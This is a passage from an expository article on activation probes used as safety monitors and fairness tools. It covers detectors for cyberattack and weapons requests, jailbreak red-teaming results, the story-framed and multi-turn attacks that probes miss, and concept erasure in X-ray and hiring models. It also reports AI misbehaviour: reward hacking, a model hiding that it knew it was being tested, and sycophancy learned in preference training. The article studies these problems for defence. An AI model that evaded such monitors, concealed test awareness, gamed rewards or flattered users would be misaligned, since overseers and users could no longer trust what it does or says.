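Kramár and colleagues compared these options on probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories and were often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and returns the highest average. The last column below gives a weighted error over nine test sets, including short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

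| Detector | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long ordinary prompts (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Same, but trained on long prompts too | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe (highest window) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
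| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe performed nearly as well without any long training examples. Its design mattered much more than luck in training. The best design had a typical weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the averaging probe, while picking the best of 100 training runs usually lowered the error by only 0.3 points.

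Scoring an answer while the model is still writing it raises another difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one moves on to a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score sₜ at each position t, and then weight the error at that position by

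wₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on whichever position looks most harmful, and training pushes that score down. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

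The final step is to set a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed and 2 for the false-alarm rate on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

### Why rare harms need a second stage

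That lopsided weighting makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its probe flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. This is a very good probe, with an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests but also flags 99,990 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

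At these rates, Kramár and colleagues' weights make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts. The right ratio depends on how much damage an attack could do and on what happens to a user after a false alarm.

The consequences of a false alarm are much milder if the probe only decides which requests a stronger classifier should read. Say the second classifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones:

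| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 99,990 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 855 | about 1,000 |

Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and the false ones are few enough for people to review. The second classifier can be large and slow because it processes only 1% of the traffic. Rarer harms are still difficult to monitor. If only one request in a million were harmful, the same two stages would leave 8 or 9 true alarms among about 1,000 false ones.

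The example also assumes that the second classifier does well on the requests the probe misclassified. A classifier that clears 99% of ordinary requests may clear far fewer of these, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. Encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues found that on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also worked better than using either alone. They tuned the weighting on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

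### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's system is designed to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

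Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10 million requests, the probe would pass on 550,000 and the system would flag 5,000. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, as in the example above, at least 4,000 of those flags would be false alarms, but a harmless request would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusal. The system used about one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads everything.

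Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system with the probe. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Nobody got all eight. This was the lowest rate of discovery among the four systems tested, but one case is too few to establish that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate found for an earlier two-stage system without probes, the testers would have found one or two. The result does suggest that probes cut the safeguard's computation to about an eighth without making it noticeably weaker. Experts outside the paid programme had broken the earlier system on all the questions, with much effort and automated tools, so the paid testers' failure to do so is limited reassurance.

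Google has drawn on Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, but the published figures come from offline tests. Unlike Anthropic's probe, theirs reads only the user's input and can settle clear cases by itself. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold trigger the safeguard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. The error bars overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the combination matches Flash at a small fraction of the running cost.

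Companies are also starting to monitor for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that there is a clear internal signal when a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored, and that probes detect this in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be welcome.

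### New attacks and new models

A probe is trained on only some kinds of text, and attackers can write other kinds. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack requests as parts of a story. Their selected probe missed 42% of these, compared with 21% for Flash. It also missed 26% of conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. But it raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless security questions, half of Flash's rate. No detector was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

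Probes can be made more robust. Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search closed about half the gap between an existing design and the best performance they thought possible. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI describe prompted probing, which adds a prompt about the monitoring task before the probe reads the activations. This takes more computation, so it loses some of the efficiency that probes offer. Training on more varied attacks also helps, but someone has to devise those attacks first.

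A separate problem is that a probe trained on one version of a model may not work on the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which developers had trained further on answers written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

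The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original test set and −0.015 to +0.053 on another. One reason is that AUROC falls slowly when the groups are well separated. If two groups lie three standard deviations apart and a rotation reduces the gap the probe measures by 10%, AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.972. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the groups, more than expected from the rotation alone.

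However, Tsatsos notes that in the sleeper-agent work, directions could be reused only between models that shared a base model.

Even within a family, an update can make the old threshold unsuitable without changing the AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get 1% false alarms. If the update raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate becomes 9.2%. In the earlier example, the probe would flag about 920,000 harmless requests instead of 99,990. An operator should therefore reset the threshold after every update. This is fairly easy because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the operator can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate from a sample of it. Checking how many attacks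 the new threshold misses still requires labelled attacks.

Tsatsos also tested whether the probes detected anything beyond alarming words. His training set, XSTest, pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same verb. On held-out XSTest questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On the second test set, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, so they had evidently learned partly to detect the appearance of harm. Those prompts came from a benchmark chosen to be difficult, and the rate in ordinary traffic would be far lower. But if prompts like these made up 1% of 10 million requests, they alone would produce 29,000 to 42,000 false alarms, often affecting novelists, nurses and security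 staff with legitimate reasons to ask.

Anthropic's probe had a milder version of the same fault, flagging harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Here too, a second stage can correct many of these errors, but it can't catch an attack that the probe never passed on. This favours a low threshold for the probe, which explains why the probe passes on about a hundred times as many exchanges as Anthropic's full system finally flags.

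### Showing users what a chatbot infers

Users may be the people best placed to act on probes for protected attributes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that an open chat model internally represents characteristics of its user. They trained probes to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and displayed the results live beside the conversation. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing this information, and it helped them notice biased behaviour.

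The dashboard also let users change the model's estimates. This makes it more useful than a display alone, because reading "female" from the activations shows only that the model encodes gender. If a user switches the estimate to male and the salary advice changes, that is evidence that the model relies on gender when giving that advice, provided the switch altered nothing else. Job applicants can't do this with a résumé screener because they never see the model at work, but an employer could use the same controls in testing.

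Monitoring creates a privacy risk. A dashboard turns a guess encoded in thousands of numbers into an explicit statement about someone who may never have disclosed the attribute, and a company could store that statement. Erasure at least avoids creating this record. Chen and colleagues' design limits the harm by showing the guess to that person, who can see when it is wrong.

A fixed dashboard also covers only the attributes its designers thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that restriction by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions. The descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation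 when the context implied them, without a separate probe for each. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so.

However, the training does not reward descriptions for being faithful. Fel and colleagues point out that a report from an external model may reflect that model's own knowledge rather than what the monitored model represents. If the description of a nurse's message mentions a woman, the stereotype may have come from the describing model. A trained probe can make a similar mistake, but researchers can measure its accuracy on labelled examples more easily than they can check free text.

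### Five levels of monitoring

Advocates of monitoring have to specify what still counts as monitorable after a model changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word broadly, for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. It also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Fel and colleagues ask more narrowly who can still read a given concept. They rank the five readers listed in the first section by how much of the original linear probe has to change.

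| Level | Reader | What changes from the original monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same linear probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A newly trained linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| 3 | A newly trained nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Everything, including the model |

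Suppose an employer updates its résumé screener and the old gender probe's accuracy falls to chance. If a newly trained linear probe works, the concept has moved to another direction, and the employer needs only fresh labels to restore the monitor. If only a nonlinear probe works, the average activations of men and women may match while their spreads differ, as in the earlier example of a tight cluster inside a loose one. If both fail at that layer but a probe works at another, the original layer was a poor choice for monitoring. If only a separate model can infer gender from the résumé, the résumé contains that information, but there is no evidence that the screener still encodes it.

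Tsatsos's successful transfers are at level 1, the most convenient level for an operator because the existing probe keeps working. Anthropic's cascade combines a level 1 probe with a level 5 classifier, so one can fail without the other failing. Levels 2 to 4 are less useful for catching a problem as it happens, since someone must first notice that the old probe has stopped working and then collect labelled examples from the new model. This limitation matters most when developers use a probe's score in training, because training can then change the activations that the probe reads.

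## The case for keeping the concept but stopping decisions from relying on it

A gender probe doesn't show whether a résumé screener's score depends on gender. Advocates of the third position therefore leave gender in the activations and train or edit the model until changing an applicant's gender no longer changes the score.

Supporters of this approach object to erasure and monitoring mainly because models may encode a great deal that they never use. Erasing an unused concept can't make any decision fairer, and it may damage useful information that shares its coordinates. A monitor for an unused concept raises alarms even though the concept affects no decision. If a model's errors fall unequally on men and women for some other reason, an employer who has erased gender may stop looking for the cause.

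### Deleting a concept to see whether the model used it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model relies on a property. If it does, deleting the property should make the model worse at its task. They used INLP, the repeated projection described earlier, to delete grammatical properties from BERT's last-layer activations. Without changing the rest of the model, they then measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, it did so 94% of the time.

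| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest class), % | Words right after deleting the property, % | Words right after deleting as many random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
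| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the damage from deletion (0.085), though six points are too few to say much about the general relationship.

The last column matters because any large deletion hurts a model. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three of the properties. With INLP, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones for two of the three, so the test could not show whether BERT relied on those two. With LEACE, which needs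 to delete far fewer directions, removing the 45 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does rely on part of speech, but most of the accuracy loss in the original experiment came from damage to other information.

A finding that a model doesn't rely on a concept also applies only to the task tested. In the table's results, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT apparently uses this information slightly when it predicts a hidden word.

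### Race and sex in chest X-rays

The same question arose in medicine after Gichoya and colleagues found that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists don't appear able to do. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a more recent model with three experienced radiologists on 480 X-rays, and again demographics could be predicted better from the model's activations than by the radiologists. Gichoya and colleagues also froze networks trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer on them to predict race. The new layer could do so, and they concluded that disease models probably use racial cues in their decisions.

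In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed that this conclusion does not follow. They ran the same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and its features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, the same as the disease model's. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67. The test trains a new last layer, which learns its own weighting of the features, and the disease output may weight them differently. A strong enough probe will detect a concept the model relies on, but it can also detect one the model doesn't use.

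Some of the apparent unfairness came from the test data. With the same threshold for all patients, the models wrongly declared patients free of disease at rates that differed by race. Most of this difference disappeared when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to equalise age and disease prevalence across racial groups. Black patients remained at a disadvantage for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race to detect it, but they note that their methods could miss a weak link.

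A more direct test is to vary how strongly a model encodes the attribute and check whether unfairness changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, added a second output that predicted the patient's age. Training could reward the shared features for helping to predict age or, as in adversarial erasure, penalise them for it. By varying the strength of this reward or penalty, they produced 125 models that encoded very different amounts of age information. They measured unfairness by how much the models' error rates changed with the patient's age.

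For pleural effusion, the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when some of the training images were dropped so that patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without. When the ages were balanced instead, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Only some of the models used age as a shortcut, even when they encoded it about equally well. Among models from which a probe could guess age to within about nine years, performance differed by 47% per decade of life after training on the skewed data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

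Brown and colleagues also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of their altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For acne, they concluded that the model's large age gap did not come from a shortcut. But the correlation was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut for effusion, so it would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive.

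### The best counter-evidence

The strongest X-ray evidence for erasure comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one Boston hospital and found that models encoding demographics more strongly tended to be less fair. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to rule out disease, and 0.71 for race when it was to detect effusion.

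They also found that choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on data from the training source was a poor way to find one that would remain fair on data from elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, fairness on the training source was negatively correlated with fairness elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about the attribute worked better, and adversarial erasure gave the best average fairness of the six training methods.

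These results are compatible with the third position, because training that removes race also removes any reliance on race. Encoding would then correlate with unfairness even if it were harmless in itself, and Brown and colleagues' two groups of models suggest that encoding can be harmless. A pattern across models also may not hold within a single model. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that three X-ray encoders ranked in the same order by how strongly they encode demographics and by how much they leak about patients. But within each encoder, the patients whose demographics were encoded most strongly were no more vulnerable than the others.

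Yang and colleagues still have a practical point, because a hospital that buys a model often can't measure in advance how much the model will rely on race with new patients and equipment, but it can measure how strongly the model encodes race. Their comparison included no method that penalises reliance directly, so it doesn't show whether such a method would carry over to new hospitals as well as erasure did.

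### Three quantities that come apart

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding, use and unfairness on the same activations. They studied six models, using data on 24 attributes and ten X-ray findings from 60,518 patients. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from that attribute, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder, and recorded how far the classifier's AUROC fell.

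| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for it | Fall in disease AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and contributed almost nothing. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in that hospital's patients explained about half of the variation in contribution. Removing race also did little for fairness, changing the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened the difference to 0.079, apparently because the classifier lost more useful information about some groups than others.

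Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that disease detection doesn't need race, but weaker evidence that classifiers don't use it. They trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could make up for the lost information by using other features. Their measure also depends on accuracy, so it can miss a model's reliance on an attribute that doesn't make it more accurate.

Such a measure can miss differences in false alarm rates between groups. Suppose patients' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick patients. If 20% of patients are Black and a faulty model adds 0.3 to each of their scores, the overall AUROC falls only from 0.921 to 0.920. But at a threshold that gives 10% of healthy White patients a false alarm, 16% of healthy Black patients get one.

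Differences of this kind are common. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups within each of two hospitals for 117 X-ray models. No model's AUROC differed significantly between groups. (Kim and colleagues' gap of 0.07 is the maximum minus the minimum over four groups, some of them small, so chance alone would make it positive.) But at the shared threshold, the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

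The gaps also appeared with an untrained encoder, so they don't depend on anything an encoder learned about race. They could still arise in the classifier on top, or reflect real differences in age and illness between the groups, as Glocker and colleagues found for one label. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model. To use separate thresholds, the hospital would need to know each patient's race when it makes the decision, which is an argument against erasing that information everywhere.

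To find out whether a given model adds something to Black patients' scores, one has to change race in the activations, keep the rest fixed, and compare the scores.

### Penalising the response

Fel and colleagues make that comparison part of training, under the name reliance shaping. They split the model at a chosen layer. The encoder turns the input into an activation z, and the readout turns z into a score s(z). The readout may be a single weighted sum or many layers. Given a concept direction v of length 1, the activation's position along it is z·v. The method measures a response r(z), meaning how the score reacts when that position changes, and penalises the square of it:

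total loss = task loss + λ × average of r(z)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fel and colleagues tried several measures of the response, including these three:

- **Gradient:** r(z) = ∇s(z)·v, the slope of the score along the concept direction.
- **Gradient times input:** r(z) = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v), the slope multiplied by the activation's position along the direction.
- **Shuffle:** r(z) = s(z′) − s(z), where z′ is the same activation with its position along v replaced by that of a random other example.

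For a linear readout, s(z) = a·z + c, the slope is the same everywhere, and ∇s(z) is simply a. If z̃ is the other example in the shuffle, the three responses become

a·v, (a·v)(z·v) and (a·v)(z̃·v − z·v)

Squaring and averaging them gives three penalties. Each is (a·v)² times a multiplier, which is 1 for the first, the average of (z·v)² for the second, and twice the variance of z·v for the third. All three multipliers are positive as long as the examples differ along v, so each penalty is zero exactly when a·v = 0, meaning the readout's weights are orthogonal to the concept direction. This is the condition from the first section for a score that doesn't depend on gender.

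Suppose that every senior applicant in a screener's training data is a man and every junior applicant is a woman. Each applicant's activation has two coordinates, seniority and gender, which are both 1 for the senior men and −1 for the junior women. Past recruiters scored the senior applicants 2 and the junior ones −2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit these scores perfectly, and ordinary training that starts from zero weights ends at (1, 1). A senior woman, whose activation is (1, −1), scores 0 with the weights (1, 1) and 2 with (2, 0).

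More training data of the same kind would not help, because no example distinguishes the two solutions. The gradient penalty distinguishes them, since it equals λ for (1, 1) and zero for (2, 0). Fel and colleagues prove this more generally for linear readouts. If at least one of the best solutions to the task ignores the concept, then any positive λ selects only solutions that ignore it. The proof does not cover tasks for which the concept is truly informative, where reducing the penalty conflicts with doing the task well.

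With nonlinear readouts, the versions can disagree. A score might be flat around the typical positions of men and women but jump somewhere between them. The gradient is then zero for nearly every applicant, even though gender strongly affects the score. Shuffling would reveal the jump because it moves applicants from one side to the other.

### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on a standard image-recognition problem. They combined cut-out birds with backgrounds so that all landbirds in the 2,066 training images appeared on land and all waterbirds on water. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

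Ordinary training of DINOv2, a general image model, reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy. Adding a reliance penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. The method needed extra data to estimate the background direction. Fel and colleagues used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the type of bird. For a résumé screener, the equivalent would be a few dozen résumés, each in a man's and a woman's version.

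Some penalties in effect erased the concept at the layer where they were applied. The gradient penalty left the original background probe with an AUROC near 1.0, but the most accurate penalties brought it close to chance, and a newly trained nonlinear probe failed as well. Gradient times input can have this effect because training can shrink the product either by making the readout ignore the concept or by making the encoder stop representing it, which sets z·v to zero. In the experiment, gradient times input merged the clusters of images with land and water backgrounds, whereas the gradient penalty left them separate.

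A developer who wants to keep the concept can stop training from changing the z·v factor, or apply the penalty earlier in the network. At the ninth block of DINOv2, every version kept the original probe's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0. Worst-group accuracy was somewhat lower, ranging from 85.9% for gradient times input to 93.8% for shuffle.

The direction also moved during training. When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed, the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover, so they re-estimated v every 100 steps. If the estimates were too far apart, the score's response to the background could grow back between them. Re-estimating v every 50 steps was frequent enough to counter this, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

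### Which direction to penalise

In a version of the experiment with a frozen encoder, penalising the difference-of-means direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising a trained probe's direction gave about 80%, although both directions came from the same balanced images.

In the toy case from the first section, the difference of means was (2, 0) and the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8). A penalty on the probe's direction allows the readout to have weights (0.8, 1), because 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. But moving an applicant by (2, 0), from the men's average to the women's, still changes that score by 1.6. A penalty on the difference of means allows only weights along (0, 1), so the same move doesn't change the score. The probe's direction is the wrong one to penalise because it includes the second coordinate, which helps the probe detect gender but has the same average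 for men and women.

The difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups of examples, so if the women's résumés used for the estimate are also more junior, the penalty will also discourage the model from using seniority. Paired examples, like the birds on two backgrounds, avoid this problem.

The result of an intervention also depends on where in the model it is made. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took images with a misleading cue, such as a background, and replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from a matching image without it. This undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the image's representation. A test of only one location in a late layer could therefore miss a model's heavy reliance on the cue. The influence of a first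 name in a résumé can similarly spread to every later token, which is a reason to test the final score as well as the activations.

### Chest drains mistaken for the disease

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, which makes it useless for untreated patients. Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO, using 1,152 X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung with a drain and half showing neither.

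The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training. The same readout reached 56.0% when trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Penalties for relying on the drain direction closed most of this gap when that direction was estimated from 600 labelled X-rays.

Fel and colleagues then worked without the drain labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and had a language model rate how likely each was to be a misleading cue. In one prompt they asked about tubes and drains, and in another only about anything that isn't evidence of the disease. The second prompt also turned up electrode leads, text printed on the image and the image's borders. Penalising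 up to eight directions built from these features did as well as the balanced data, and some versions did better.

If this works more widely, developers could correct shortcuts they hadn't thought of, which would answer a common complaint about methods that need a named concept. But the test set had only 25 patients in each of the four groups, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The target was also low, since 56% accuracy in the worst group is 14 patients out of 25, barely better than chance. Erasure methods did about as well here, as expected with a frozen encoder and a linear readout. The penalty's advantage here is that information about the drain can still be read from the representation, for example to check how the model treats patients who have one.

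### Sycophancy with no visible source

In the third experiment, the unwanted concept was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Blank and colleagues had found that it rose sharply in the open language model OLMo 3 during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. They measured sycophancy by asking factual questions, telling the model its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed the answer.

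The cause was hard to find in the data. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than chosen ones. Most of the chosen answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family. The large model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. OLMo 3 may have learned the difference between the two models' general behaviour from pairs that look harmless individually. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

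Fel and colleagues applied the penalty to the preference margin, which is how much more the model favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. With gradient times input, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gained nearly all the benefits of preference training on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed near the earlier level. The method also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters, with similar values of λ. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and lowering the learning rate each reduced the benefits in proportion to the sycophancy it prevented.

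This is the most useful of the three results, because nobody could have fixed the problem by correcting individual examples. In theory, the penalties are interchangeable for a linear readout, but in this experiment several of the others, including shuffle, did no better than a lower learning rate. So a developer has to try several versions and check how the model behaves. The measure of sycophancy is also narrow, since a model that never admits a mistake would score perfectly.

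The concept remained readable, although the original probe detected it less reliably. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, so its chance of ranking a random pair of examples wrongly rose from 1.9% to 6.9%. A newly trained linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. This result falls between the first and second of the five levels of monitoring.

### Deleting the concept only during training

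Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a similar aim. It deletes the unwanted concept's directions from the activations while the model trains on a new task, so the model has to learn the task without using the concept. The deletion stops after training.

Fel and colleagues' analysis of linear networks suggests that ablation, unlike a reliance penalty, leaves weights along the deleted direction at their old values, because training doesn't correct them. Suppose the screener with one senior and one gender coordinate starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5) instead of zero. With the gender coordinate deleted, training moves the weights to (2, 0.5). When the gender coordinate is restored, a senior man scores 2.5 and a senior woman 1.5. A reliance penalty would have pushed the gender weight to zero. In this simple case, ablation prevents a model from learning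 a new reliance but doesn't remove an existing one. It should therefore work better for a model that would learn an unwanted reliance during fine-tuning than for one that already has it.

Ablation also applies the same rule to every input, whereas a penalty can depend on the input. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a breed of spaniel by its tongue when the tongue was visible and otherwise by its ears, and confirmed the effect by masking parts of the images. A hospital could in principle use a conditional penalty to let a model consider sex when it interprets one test but not another, which neither erasure nor ablation allows.

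Both methods protect only the decisions they are applied to. If a hiring platform trains its own score not to depend on gender and then shares the underlying embeddings, an employer who trains a new classifier on them using biased past decisions can reintroduce the dependence. The same can happen within a company that attaches a second readout to the same encoder, for example to set salary offers. The case for leaving the concept in place is therefore strongest when an organisation controls and can test every decision made from the representation.

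## Whether an erased concept can be recovered or rebuilt

A platform that shares résumé embeddings can't test every decision employers will make with them, so it needs erasure that still works after the embeddings leave its control. But after erasure, the concept may remain in a form that linear probes can't detect, later training may encode it in a new direction, or a model may infer it from proxies that the edit didn't remove.

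### Early warnings

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a newly trained attacker could partly recover race, gender and age from representations that had defeated the original adversary. That adversary may have been too weak or poorly trained. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe tends to use features unrelated to the concept, even when they don't improve its accuracy, a problem that better training doesn't fix.

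Their proof covers the easiest case for the probe, where some coordinates hold only the concept, others hold only the task, and the concept's coordinates are enough to classify every training example correctly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression reaches the same solution on such data if trained for long enough.) The probe will still put weight on the task coordinates if these happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary.

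Suppose each activation has a gender coordinate and a seniority coordinate. Two women lie at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two men at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The gender coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. But the woman nearest the boundary is more senior than the man nearest it, so tilting the probe towards (1, 0.5) raises the margin to 1.12. Training therefore selects the tilted probe, although it is no more accurate.

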